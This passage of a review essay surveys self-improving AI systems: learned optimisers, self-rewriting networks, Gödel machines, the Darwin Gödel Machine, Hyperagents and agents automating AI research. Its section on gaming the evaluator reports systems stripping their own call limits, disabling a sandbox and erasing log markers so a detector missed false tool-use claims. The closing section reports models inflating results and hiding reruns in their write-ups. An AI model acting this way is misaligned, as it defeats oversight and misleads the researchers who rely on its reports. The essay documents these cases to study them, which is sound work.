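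VeLO was less reliable than these averages suggest. On a wider set of 109 tasks, its median speed-up over a common baseline was 2.18, compared with 1.75 for the heavily tuned NAdamW, but at the fifth percentile VeLO's speed-up was 0.02 and NAdamW's was 1.07. VeLO also fell behind on models with more than about 500 million parameters and on runs of more than 200,000 steps. On a language model with 8 billion parameters, it did worse than an untuned standard optimiser that used a quarter as much data per step. In one reinforcement-learning test, a simulated four-legged robot trained with VeLO learned only to stand still.

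Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023), in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, independently tested VeLO on four larger tasks against five hand-written optimisers at their default settings. The table leaves out three of these optimisers.

| Training loss after a fixed number of steps | Adam | NAdamW | VeLO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting clicks on advertisements | 0.1225 | 0.1220 | 0.1229 |
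| Reconstructing medical scans | 0.2702 | 0.2750 | 0.2804 |
| Classifying ImageNet photographs | 0.0470 | 0.0470 | 0.1046 |
| Predicting properties of molecules | 0.0165 | 0.0197 | 0.0153 |

VeLO had the lowest training loss only on the molecules. It also had the lowest loss on held-out ImageNet photographs, but no optimiser was best in every comparison. Rezk and colleagues also found that VeLO still has a setting that needs tuning, because the user must specify how many steps the run will take. When they entered the number that would fill the time limit, VeLO reached the target training loss on molecules but not on advertisements. When they entered three quarters of that number, it reached the target on advertisements but not on molecules.

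The two teams got opposite results on the molecule task. In Metz and colleagues' tests, it was the only task of its kind on which VeLO lost to Adam, but they had given Adam 20 tuning trials. Rezk and colleagues gave Adam no tuning trials, and VeLO won. VeLO may therefore be most useful to people who don't have time to tune an optimizer.

Whether VeLO was worth training depends on how much people use it. A fourfold speed-up saves 45 minutes on a one-hour run, so it would take about 3.9 million such runs to recover the 4,000 TPU-months used to train it. If each use also replaced 15 one-hour tuning trials, about 200,000 runs would be enough. Using VeLO on large models would recover the compute much sooner, but it is weakest on those.

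### Learned rules for reinforcement learning

Most reinforcement learning agents learn to predict something, typically their future reward, and use the prediction to judge which actions were better than expected. People normally design this part of the update rule, deciding what the agent should predict and how it should use the prediction. The 2020 paper *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* describes an attempt to learn both.

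*Discovered Policy Optimisation*, from 2022, notes that attempts to discover such algorithms with little built-in structure had not yet succeeded. The researchers therefore kept a known mathematical framework and trained one function within it. They then studied the learned function and wrote a short formula that captured its main features. Like Lion, the formula is easier to analyse than a neural network.

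*Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes a successful update rule with much less built-in structure. The rule was learned from the combined experience of many agents in many complex environments. It determines how an agent updates both its behaviour and its predictions, and nobody specified what the predictions should mean. Some turned out to carry information about upcoming large rewards and about how varied the agent's future actions would be.

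One version, Disco57, had an average score of 13.86 on the Atari video-game benchmark, leaving out the highest and lowest quarters of results, which was better than any rule people had designed. (These scores normally set random play at 0 and a human player at 1.) Oh and colleagues had discovered the rule on Atari games, so its results in other environments are stronger evidence. It also worked well on ProcGen, a set of games with computer-generated levels, and on Crafter and NetHack. Disco103, learned from a more varied set of environments, did better still. VeLO had shown a similar benefit from varied training, but it beat the best hand-written methods on unfamiliar problems less consistently.

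The approach scales with compute and environments, as pretraining scales with compute and text. By the test in the first section, the gain from Disco57 to Disco103 is largely resource-driven, because the outer procedure stayed the same. It is less clear whether meta-gradients are the best way to find such rules. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* that researchers had rarely compared the alternatives.

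### Optimisers that train optimisers

A learned optimiser is itself a neural network, so it can train another learned optimiser. Metz and colleagues tried this with their 2020 optimiser. For the first 10,000 updates, it trained new optimisers from scratch about as well as Adam did. After that, the new optimisers got worse, probably because the original had trained only on runs of up to 10,000 steps.

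In that experiment, Adam had trained the first optimiser. Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers*, removed Adam. They started with ten optimisers with random parameters and had them train one another, using a form of population-based training. About every three hours, a program tested two of the optimisers on 100 tasks. When it copied the better one over the worse, it also copied the setting for which optimiser trained it, and half the time it then switched to a different trainer.

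At first the optimisers diverged or learned very slowly, because random networks were training them. After several days, some could train models about as well as Adam with one fixed learning rate. They then became better at training one another, and progress sped up. After ten days on 500,000 processor cores, the best outperformed Adam even when Adam's learning rate was tuned separately for each task.

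This is recursive self-improvement in the broad sense used here, and a purer case than most, because a better optimiser speeds up the production of the next one with no person or language model in between. However, Metz and colleagues measured performance on the same distribution of tasks that they used for training, so they didn't test the optimisers on unfamiliar tasks. They also didn't report a comparison with optimisers trained by Adam using the same compute. The feedback loop took the population from random parameters to the level of a good hand-written optimiser, but it may not have done so faster than Adam would have.

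People also designed the architecture, the tasks, the method for estimating the meta-gradient and the rules for comparing and copying optimisers, and all of these stayed fixed. No optimiser in the population could give itself a larger memory or add a new kind of task. Luo and colleagues would ask for evidence that an improved optimiser helps to produce its own next improvement. The accelerating curves suggest that it did. A cleaner test would freeze the optimisers doing the training partway through and measure how much progress slowed.

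The group tried again in 2022, using about 4,000 machines to have VeLO train a new copy of its own design. The meta-loss fell for about 500 steps and then diverged. VeLO did train an older, simpler design, and the result matched tuned Adam on more than half of the test tasks but did not surpass it. Metz and colleagues concluded that self-improving optimisers were "currently out of reach". VeLO's training set had included some learned optimisers, but they evidently weren't similar enough to VeLO. Making an optimiser more complex can improve it but also make its successor harder to train.

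### Networks that rewrite their own weights

The optimisers in the 2021 experiment changed one another. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in the early 1990s that a network could change its own weights, including those that determine how it changes. Irie and colleagues built a practical version. Its core is a table of weights, W, which changes with every input x:

y, k, q, β = W s(x)

W ← W + σ(β) [W s(q) − W s(k)] s(k)ᵀ

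The output y is the network's answer, and the other three outputs specify a change to W. The key k selects part of W, the query q determines that part's new content, and β determines how far to move towards it. The function s turns its input into positive numbers that add up to one, σ keeps the rate set by β between 0 and 1, and ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row.

Suppose s(k) is 1 for one column of W and 0 for the rest. If an entry in that column is 2, the query produces 6 and the rate is 0.5, the entry becomes 2 + 0.5 × (6 − 2) = 4. Since W also produces k, q and β, this change can affect how the network next changes W.

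Irie and colleagues trained several networks to play six ProcGen games, then tested them on new levels. One control had almost exactly the same number of parameters as the self-referential network but could not change its parameters while playing. Another control, DeltaNet, used a fixed set of weights to change a second set.

| Network | What changes during play | Score on training levels | Score on new levels |
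|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Nothing | 27.0 | 15.3 |
| DeltaNet | Weights, by a fixed learned rule | 35.0 | 18.6 |
| Self-referential | Weights and the learned rule | 34.6 | 20.0 |

Changing the weights during play clearly helped, but it's much less clear that changing the rule did. The self-referential network beat DeltaNet by 1.4 points on new levels, but each score varied by nearly 2 points between tests. On Mini-ImageNet, the two were level with one example per class, and DeltaNet was 1.3 points ahead with five. The best evidence for changing the rule comes from a test in which the pictures switched without warning from handwritten characters to Mini-ImageNet. After the switch, the self-referential network averaged 53.3% and DeltaNet 50.4%. One would expect an adjustable rule to help with such a switch, though in the game experiments the network's update rates stayed between 0.50 and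 0.65, so that part of the rule hardly changed.

Gradient descent trained only the initial table, and the program restored that table whenever a game ended, so improvements made in one game could not carry over to the next. The formula for changing W never changed. When Irie and colleagues reset the table at short fixed intervals, the score on new levels fell to 16.1, close to the control's, so the benefit depended on letting changes build up over a whole game.

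Longer-lasting changes would be riskier. Irie and colleagues warn that a network's changes to itself may not preserve the objective it was trained for. Their network applies every change it produces, whereas the Gödel machine, a theoretical design, must prove a change useful before making it. *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* (2023) later used the same kind of table in place of a transformer's attention, to learn a series of tasks without forgetting the earlier ones. Gradient descent again trained only the table's starting values.

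## Programs that rewrite their own improvement procedure

Irie and colleagues' network could change its weights but not the formula for changing them. A computer program can in principle rewrite all of its own code, including the part that looks for improvements. This makes mistakes more serious, because a bad rewrite could damage the program's ability to make later improvements, or even to recognise them.

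### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, proposed that a program able to rewrite itself should do so only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The Gödel machine, which he named after the logician Kurt Gödel, starts with a problem solver and a proof searcher. The problem solver can be any ordinary learning program. The machine also has axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code, any known facts about its environment, and its utility function, which is a formula that defines success. Utility is typically the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's lifetime.

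While the problem solver works, the proof searcher generates possible rewrites and looks for a proof that

utility of switching to the rewrite now > utility of keeping the current code

When the proof searcher finds a proof that a rewrite would be an improvement according to the machine's utility function, the machine runs the rewrite. It can replace any of the software, including the proof searcher. It can also replace the utility function, but only if the change is an improvement according to the existing one.

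The right-hand side includes everything the current code might do later, such as finding a better rewrite. If another hour of searching would probably produce a much better one, the inequality is false and the machine keeps searching. A rewrite that brought a quick gain but damaged the proof searcher would also fail if the lost improvements were worth more than the gain. Schmidhuber therefore calls every accepted rewrite globally optimal. But if the axioms describe the environment wrongly, a valid proof can still lead to a harmful change.

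### Why nobody has built a complete one

Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. So some useful rewrites may have no proof, and the machine would have to ignore them. Schmidhuber replies that people can't do much about such rewrites either. This reply seems weak, because engineers often adopt useful changes without proof. For example, they started using Adam to train neural networks without first proving that it would work well for them.

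Finding proofs is also slow. Schmidhuber's initial searcher tries short programs that generate proofs, and gives longer programs a smaller share of the running time. If the programming language has ten instructions, a given 20-instruction program gets about 1 in 10²⁰ of the steps. At a billion steps a second, the searcher would run for about 3,000 years for each step it gave that program. The machine could later replace this searcher with a faster one, but only after finding a proof that the replacement was worthwhile.

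Writing the axioms may be even harder. Schmidhuber points out that a proof need not calculate the exact utility of a rewrite. For example, it may be easy to show that doubling a subroutine's speed is worth the time it takes to install the change. But many important changes to an AI system alter what it does as well as how fast it runs. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a new testing tool for a coding agent, which might help one language model but hinder another. Proving the tool's value would require a formal description of how the model behaves on the tasks it will meet, which nobody knows how to write.

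### Replacing proof with tests

Self-modifying programs that relied on experience are older than the Gödel machine. EURISKO, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat developed in the late 1970s and early 1980s, stored its rules of thumb in the same form as the concepts they operated on, so its rules could modify other rules, including those for creating new ones. EURISKO helped Lenat win a national tournament for designing fleets of fictional spaceships in 1981 and again in 1982. But Lenat regularly guided the program and discarded bad results, and Schmidhuber describes EURISKO as "human-assisted" and "non-autonomous". Its progress stalled, and in 1984 Lenat turned to building Cyc, a huge database of the common-sense knowledge that he thought such programs lacked.

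Schmidhuber's group had used a method that periodically undid self-modifications unless the program had earned reward faster since making them. These early systems lacked a good source of proposed modifications. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) dates practical versions of the Gödel machine to the arrival of capable language-model agents.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses the company's Gemini language models to propose changes to a program. A person supplies the program and an evaluator, and an evolutionary search keeps the better versions. AlphaEvolve sped up part of Gemini's training code by 23% on average, which cut Gemini's total training time by about 1%. Later Gemini models trained with the faster code can then be used in AlphaEvolve, though the search procedure itself doesn't change. The feedback is also weak. If training compute grows fivefold a year,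 it takes a little over two days to grow by 1%.

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, applied an improvement program to itself. Their improver, I, takes a utility function u, a first attempt at a solution s, and a language model L, and returns a better solution. The original version simply asks the model for several candidates and keeps the one that scores highest. An improver is also a program, so the same procedure can try to improve it:

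I_t = I_{t−1}(û, I_{t−1}, L)

Here û is the average score of the solutions that an improver produces on a set of practice tasks. GPT-4 suggested improvers based on genetic algorithms and other standard search methods. The language model itself never changed, so Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues don't consider this full recursive self-improvement.

The Darwin Gödel Machine edits a coding agent. It starts with a language model and a simple scaffold, which is the code, prompts and tools that let a model act as an agent. In each round, it picks an agent from an archive, examines the agent's past failures and proposes one new feature. The agent then adds the feature to its own code. If the new version runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than the agent it was built from.

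In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) noticed that a fixed, hand-written prompt produced these proposals. They combined the part of an agent that performs tasks with the part that proposes and makes changes, so that the agent could rewrite both.

| System | What it can rewrite | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | Programs that people give it, including training code for Gemini | Search procedure, evaluator |
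| STOP | The program that improves other programs | Language model, evaluator, number of rounds |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's tools, prompts and workflow | Language model, evaluator, prompt for proposing changes, rule for choosing parents |
| Hyperagents | The agent's code, including the part that proposes changes | Language model, evaluator, tasks and, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents |

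*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* describes Hyperagents as fully open-ended, which seems too strong given the last column. The system by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues moves the fixed boundary outwards, but they note that every real system has one, if only its hardware and objective.

### Choosing which version to build on

Always building on the best agent so far can lead to a dead end. Hyperagents therefore chooses parents at random, with weights that depend on each agent's score a and its number of working children n:

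weight = 1/(1 + e^(−10(a − m))) × 1/(1 + n)

where m is the average of the three highest scores in the archive. If m is 0.4, an agent with a score of 0.5 and four children has a weight of 0.146. An agent with a score of only 0.2 but no children has a weight of 0.119, so the system is almost as likely to choose it. The Darwin Gödel Machine uses a similar rule.

In its main run, two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents. A search that kept only improvements would have discarded them. Cao and Yang suggest using exploratory populations to preserve ideas that seem useless at first but may help later. An archive is a simple way to do this, though the same evaluator still determines which descendants count as successful.

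Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also let their system rewrite the rule for choosing parents, starting from random choice. In all five runs, it soon produced variants of a standard formula that gives a bonus to rarely tried options. The average test score on two kinds of task was 0.428 with random choice, 0.491 with the rewritten rules and 0.532 with a hand-written rule. None of the differences was statistically significant.

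### Gains on coding tasks

Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran the Darwin Gödel Machine for 80 rounds over two weeks on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from software projects. The agents used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The share of problems solved rose from 20% to 50%, about the same as for the best open-source agent the SWE-bench team had checked, but lower than for the best proprietary ones.

A programmer might have made many of the same changes. The starting agent could only view or replace whole files, while later agents could view particular lines and replace particular strings. Later agents also made several attempts at a problem and had a language model choose the best. This uses more compute for each problem, so part of the gain may come from the extra compute, even though the scaffold changed.

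The team then removed parts of the system. Polyglot, the other benchmark in the table, consists of smaller exercises in several programming languages.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent makes every modification | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always build on the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, always build on the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

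The archive mattered most, because without it one bad modification could hold back everything that followed. Letting improved agents make the modifications added another 11 points on SWE-bench and 10 on Polyglot.

These comparisons are somewhat uncertain. The team repeated the full system three times on Polyglot, with an average of 40.7% and a standard deviation of 2.3 points, but reported no repeats for the reduced versions. The final SWE-bench scores used at most 200 problems, so the standard error of a 50% score is about 3.5 points. Picking the best of many agents also favours those that got lucky in testing.

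Hyperagents did no better at coding than the Darwin Gödel Machine. Its median score on the Polyglot subset rose from 14% to 34% over five runs, compared with 38% for the older system. This isn't surprising, because a better coding agent is usually better at editing its own code, and the Darwin Gödel Machine already benefits from that.

### Gains on other tasks

An agent that gets better at reviewing papers doesn't necessarily get better at programming. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues therefore also had agents predict whether conferences had accepted research papers and write reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. A single run of 100 rounds covered both tasks, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet made all the modifications.

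During the search, agents had to write rewards that taught a robot to walk forward. In the final test, the rewards had to make its body rise as high as possible. The obvious reward for height taught the robot to stand tall, but hyperagents usually wrote rewards that taught it to jump.

| Version | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.000 | 0.000 |
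| Darwin Gödel Machine adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents, starting agent makes every modification | 0.000 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The zero scores on paper decisions exaggerate the progress. The starting agent scored zero because its answers weren't in the required format, while guessing would get about half the decisions right. One intermediate agent accepted 94% of papers and still scored 52%. Hyperagents fixed the format and reached 71% accuracy, compared with 63% for an existing reviewing program. Its advantage over the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine was not statistically significant on either task, but it reached that level without anyone adapting it.

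A run used about 84 million tokens, 33 million to make modifications and the rest to test them. Every version had the same number of rounds but not the same amount of compute, because agents could rewrite themselves to make more model calls. A comparison at equal compute would show more clearly how much the better procedure contributed.

### Has the improver improved?

Better agents don't by themselves prove a better improver. Liu and colleagues write an update in roughly this form:

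X_{k+1} = I_k(X_k; Φ_k)

X is the thing being improved, I is the improver, and Φ is the feedback the improver uses. Benchmark scores usually measure X. To test I, researchers can give an old and a new improver the same starting agent, tasks and budget, then compare the agents they produce.

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues came close to this with STOP, which they had improve itself using a puzzle in which some bits of a string determine its label and some of the labels are wrong. With GPT-4, the improvers got better on average over the first three rounds. The researchers then tested one of the better improvers after four rounds on five new tasks, without further changes, and it beat the original on all of them. Its score rose from 21.2% to 75.1% on 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, but only from 20.6% to 22.1% on a harder assignment problem similar to scheduling.

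The new improver searched in several rounds and kept the three best solutions, whereas the original asked for candidates and picked one. Some of its advantage may therefore come from using more of the available model calls. The test also measured how well it improved solutions to puzzles, and a program can be good at that without being good at improving improvers. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues give this as one reason individual runs sometimes got worse from one round of self-improvement to the next.

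In the Darwin Gödel Machine, 51.3% of new agents could still edit code when improved agents made the modifications, compared with 32.5% when the starting agent made them all. This comparison is better evidence than the final scores because it measures the quality of the modifications more directly. But the rate was also only 32.5% in the system without an archive, so using modified agents as editors does not by itself make the editing reliable.

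An agent's own score can be a poor guide to how well its descendants will do. Ren and colleagues describe the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by measuring how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues used a similar idea to select improvers for the most direct test so far. They looked for agents whose descendants had made large gains within a few generations, then moved those agents to a task they had never worked on, grading solutions to olympiad-level maths problems.

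The researchers then froze each improver and gave it 50 rounds to build a better grader. They also separated the part that makes modifications from the part that performs tasks. The table shows how much the best grader's accuracy rose on held-out problems.

| What the researchers transferred | Median gain | Range over five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00 | 0.00–0.13 |
| Only the part that performs tasks | 0.10 | 0.00–0.56 |
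| Only the improver | 0.62 | 0.55–0.66 |
| Both | 0.63 | 0.54–0.63 |

Almost all of the benefit comes from the improver. Improvers from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine had a median gain of zero on the same task. The successful improvers had added tools for recording scores across generations and a memory for lessons learned. One note recorded that an earlier change had made the paper reviewer far too lenient, and a later version corrected the leniency. Such tools could plausibly help with almost any task.

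This is good evidence that the improvement procedure had improved, but the size of the effect is hard to interpret. The starting grader scored zero, again because of its output format, and the original improver usually failed to fix the format in 50 rounds. An improver that could repair the format and write a sensible prompt might have gained most of the 0.62 without being much better at harder tasks.

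In the longer runs, where improvers could keep changing for 200 rounds, systems that started with a transferred agent reached a median of 0.64, and systems that started from scratch reached 0.61. The difference was not statistically significant. The transferred improvers sped up progress, but they may not have raised the level at which progress stopped.

Neither system showed progress speeding up over a long period. Hyperagents levelled off within a few hundred rounds. An improver can become better while progress slows, because the easy changes come first and the rest are harder to find. To test for this, researchers would need to save improvers from several stages of a run and give them all the same new problem. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues state that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

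### Gaming the evaluator

A program that can rewrite itself may find ways to raise its score that its designers didn't intend. In EURISKO, one rule that had discovered nothing useful gained a very high rating by adding its name to the list of creators of valuable discoveries.

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues first put the limits on model calls in the improver's prompt. Because the improver could edit that prompt, later versions removed the limits and tried to exploit the scoring. The researchers then moved the limits into the description of the utility function. They also found GPT-4 sometimes wrote code that turned off a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to contain the program.

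Sakana AI, a company that helped to develop the Darwin Gödel Machine, described a similar case. Researchers wanted the system to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used tools, and a program detected such claims by searching for markers in the agents' logs. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, which hid the false claims from the detector without stopping them.

Keeping the evaluator outside the code that a system can edit prevents the crudest ways of gaming it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues did this and also hid the final test problems, but they note that agents could still exploit weaknesses in the training score. Requiring proof that each rewrite helps wouldn't solve this problem either, because a Gödel machine maximises whatever utility function people give it, even a badly chosen one.

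### Overfitting to the benchmark

Improvements can also be real but narrow. The Darwin Gödel Machine gained 24 percentage points on the 50 Polyglot exercises that guided the search, but only 16.5 on the full benchmark, where its score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. About a third of the apparent gain therefore came from luck or from adapting to those 50 exercises.

On SWE-bench, some information from the hidden tests could also have leaked into the agents' design. When the system proposed a new feature, its prompt included the hidden tests for the problem that the agent had attempted. However, the instructions were to propose general improvements, and the agents did not see the tests while solving problems.

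Tests on unfamiliar tasks suggest that this doesn't explain most of the gain. The agent developed on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of Polyglot, almost as much as the agent developed on Polyglot itself. The Polyglot agent transferred less well, raising the SWE-bench score from 20.0% to only 24.5%, perhaps because short exercises give little practice at navigating a large codebase.

### The limit set by the base model

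A scaffold can help a language model use its abilities, but it can't add much to them. STOP worked with GPT-4, but with the weaker GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, repeated self-improvement made the results worse. A model apparently has to be good enough to recognise and write useful changes before the loop helps.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's results also depended heavily on the model. Its Polyglot agents used OpenAI's o3-mini to solve problems, and 80 rounds of changes brought their score to 30.7%. When run on Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead, the starting agent scored 32.0% and the improved agent scored only 1.3 points higher. The changes had apparently made up for weaknesses in o3-mini that Claude didn't share.

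On SWE-bench, the new scaffold helped more with a better model. It raised the share of problems solved from 19.0% to 59.5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only from 23.0% to 33.0% with o3-mini. So a scaffold can sometimes substitute for a better model, but getting its full benefit sometimes requires one.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggested removing this limit by letting the system rewrite its own training script and produce a new language model. They left this to future work because training such models takes a lot of compute. Testing each proposed change would require a training run.

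## AI agents that carry out AI research

AI agents already run training experiments on other models, inside AI companies and in outside tests. Their importance for recursive self-improvement depends on how much of a researcher's work they can do. Epoch AI divides research at a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks and rates how far current systems automate each one. Most of the evidence fits a coarser division into three kinds of work. Agents are now very good at carrying out experiments that someone has specified, less dependable at choosing what to try next, and weakest at inventing methods.

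### Carrying out a specified experiment

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. The code must keep passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster.

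The speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is, and companies have usually tuned their real training code already, so this result doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its own models 52 times faster. AlphaEvolve, for instance, sped up part of Gemini's training code by 23%. The test is more useful for comparing models, because the task stays the same, and their results improved greatly in eleven months. The comparison with people is less complete, because it doesn't show how fast people could make the code in a week or a month.

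Models have also improved rapidly on other tests of execution. In CORE-Bench, a model must reproduce a published paper's results using its code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and close to 100% fifteen months later. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) measures tasks by how long they take skilled people and estimates the length at which models succeed half the time. That length is doubling about every 3.6 months, and for public models it now reaches up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried them.

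In all these tests, people set the goal and the measure of success. An agent that gets a reliable score after each attempt can make a lot of progress by trial and error, as the automated searches did. Its proposals are also much better than random changes.

### Choosing what to try next

An agent has more decisions to make when people give it only a goal. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine Claude agents an open problem in AI safety: how to train a strong model when the only labels come from a weaker one. The problem is a stand-in for people supervising AI systems that are smarter than they are. The weak model had 0.5 billion parameters and the strong one had 4 billion, and the main task was to predict which of two chat responses people prefer. The score is the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

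(strong model trained with the method − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak model)

For example, if the weak model is right 60% of the time and a strong model trained on correct labels is right 80% of the time, a method that reaches 70% recovers half the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23%. The agents proposed their own hypotheses, designed the experiments and shared their findings on a forum. They recovered 97% in five days, working for 800 agent-hours at a cost of about $18,000.

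The comparison favours the agents in several ways. The people were tuning published methods, not trying to invent better ones, and they put in far fewer hours. The agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked and see the test score each time, which let them adapt to the test data. They also found shortcuts. On a maths dataset, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often correct. On a coding dataset, they worked out which solutions came from the same language model and which models tended to be right. The team therefore used those two datasets only to check whether methods found on the chat data worked elsewhere.

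The best method worked on both maths and code after some retuning, while another worked on maths but failed on code. The researchers then took a method that had recovered 78% of the gap and tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. This method combines the weak model's labels with the strong model's own guesses, and relies less on labels that seem unreliable. It improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that they elicited the strong model's guesses poorly, because they tried only one way of asking for them. They also conclude that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data the agents worked with.

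Transfer was more successful in a follow-up that Anthropic published in August 2026. Agents looked for training methods that reduce failures such as deception and sycophancy. Their best method still worked on a model 4.5 times larger, and it outperformed ideas from experienced researchers. This is encouraging, although leading models are much larger still.

People also helped choose research directions in the weak-to-strong experiment. When the nine agents started without assigned directions, they soon settled on the same few approaches, such as self-training. The group improved faster and finished with a higher score when the researchers gave each agent a different direction.

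### Staying with the first plan

Individual agents also tend to stick with one approach. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) examines 1,338 attempts by agents to improve language models through further training. It separates changes in execution, such as adjusting the learning rate or fixing a bug, from changes in strategy, such as switching to another training method or adding a stage of training.

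The agents were good at carrying out experiments. Turing Post, a newsletter on AI, reports that they completed 5,111 training runs and raised the average benchmark score from 10.4% to 23.0%. But they changed strategy in only 2.1% of pairs of consecutive experiments (74 of 3,557). Agents began 76.7% of attempts with their usual strategy, which depended more on the agent than on the task. Anthropic's Claude Code mostly adjusted all of a model's parameters using example answers, while OpenAI's Codex tended to use methods that adjust only a small number of parameters.

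Sticking to a plan is sensible when the plan is good, so a low rate of switching isn't necessarily a fault. But it stayed low even where the usual strategy almost failed. The researchers tried three remedies:

- They gave the agents memory, useful skills and feedback. The average score on HumanEval, a coding test, reached 62.8%, compared with 41.4% without this help, but the agents didn't switch strategy more readily.
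- They offered human guidance. Agents then chose a different strategy at the start, but went back to small adjustments once training began.
- They gave the agents two to eight times as much compute for reasoning. This helped on easier tasks and made almost no difference on the hardest.

That last result resembles the test from the first section, in which a procedure gets a larger budget and nothing else changes. On the hardest tasks, the agents' procedure had apparently stopped producing better results with more resources. Further progress required a different method, which the agents rarely tried.

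*TraceML* (2026) collects 4,465 records of people's work on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, and compares people with two AI agents in seven of the competitions. The agents differed from people in how they explored, checked results and switched between models, and they spent more of their effort on repeated local changes. A planning tool based on these findings closed part of the gap and improved results in some competitions.

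In *FML-bench* (2026), which tests six research agents on 18 machine-learning tasks, more complex search strategies did not guarantee better results. All six agents used the same code editor and experiment runner, so differences in the results come from their strategies.

### When the person's choice was already a poor one

Anthropic also has evidence that models are getting better at choosing the next step. Its staff took sessions from early 2026 in which researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. They picked 129 moments at which the researcher took a detour that held up the work, showed various models everything up to that moment, and asked what to do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the researcher or the model had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November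 2025, won 51% of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. These rates don't show that models choose better than researchers in general, because the staff picked only moments at which the researcher had taken a detour.

This doesn't show that Mythos Preview has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because the sample included only moments when the researcher had chosen badly. Suppose a person and a model are equally skilled, and each independently makes a good choice 70% of the time. The model will still choose well in 70% of the moments when the person chose badly, so it will seem far better than the person if we look only at those moments. It could at best match the person if we looked only at moments when the person chose well.

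Anthropic also ran the second kind of comparison, on 127 moments at which the researcher's next move was already strong. The judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If the rates of 64% on detours and 20% on strong moves held everywhere, detours would have to make up more than two thirds of all moments for the judge to prefer Mythos Preview's suggestions half the time. Researchers presumably take detours less often than that.

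The judge also knew that the person's choice had led nowhere, while flaws in the model's suggestion may have gone unnoticed because nobody had carried it out. The improvement from 51% to 64% is more informative than either figure alone, because both models were tested on the same moments. It amounts to about 17 extra wins out of 129, a real but fairly modest sign of better judgement.

### Inventing a method

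To test whether a model can invent, researchers need a problem that people have solved but whose solution the model has not seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes such a test by Epoch AI. The human invention was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method for training a model on its own past mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had not seen the SDPO paper. Each model started from a strong existing method and had to invent a better one, with 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access.

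Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading. It also slowed training considerably, and when Owen and Bye compared scores after similar amounts of time, the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models' write-ups made the results look better than they were. The models had repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from random variation. If scores vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten identical runs will typically be about 1.5 points above average, even though the method hasn't improved. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its write-up entirely. A laboratory that relied on such agents would have to check everything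 they reported, which would use up some of the time saved.

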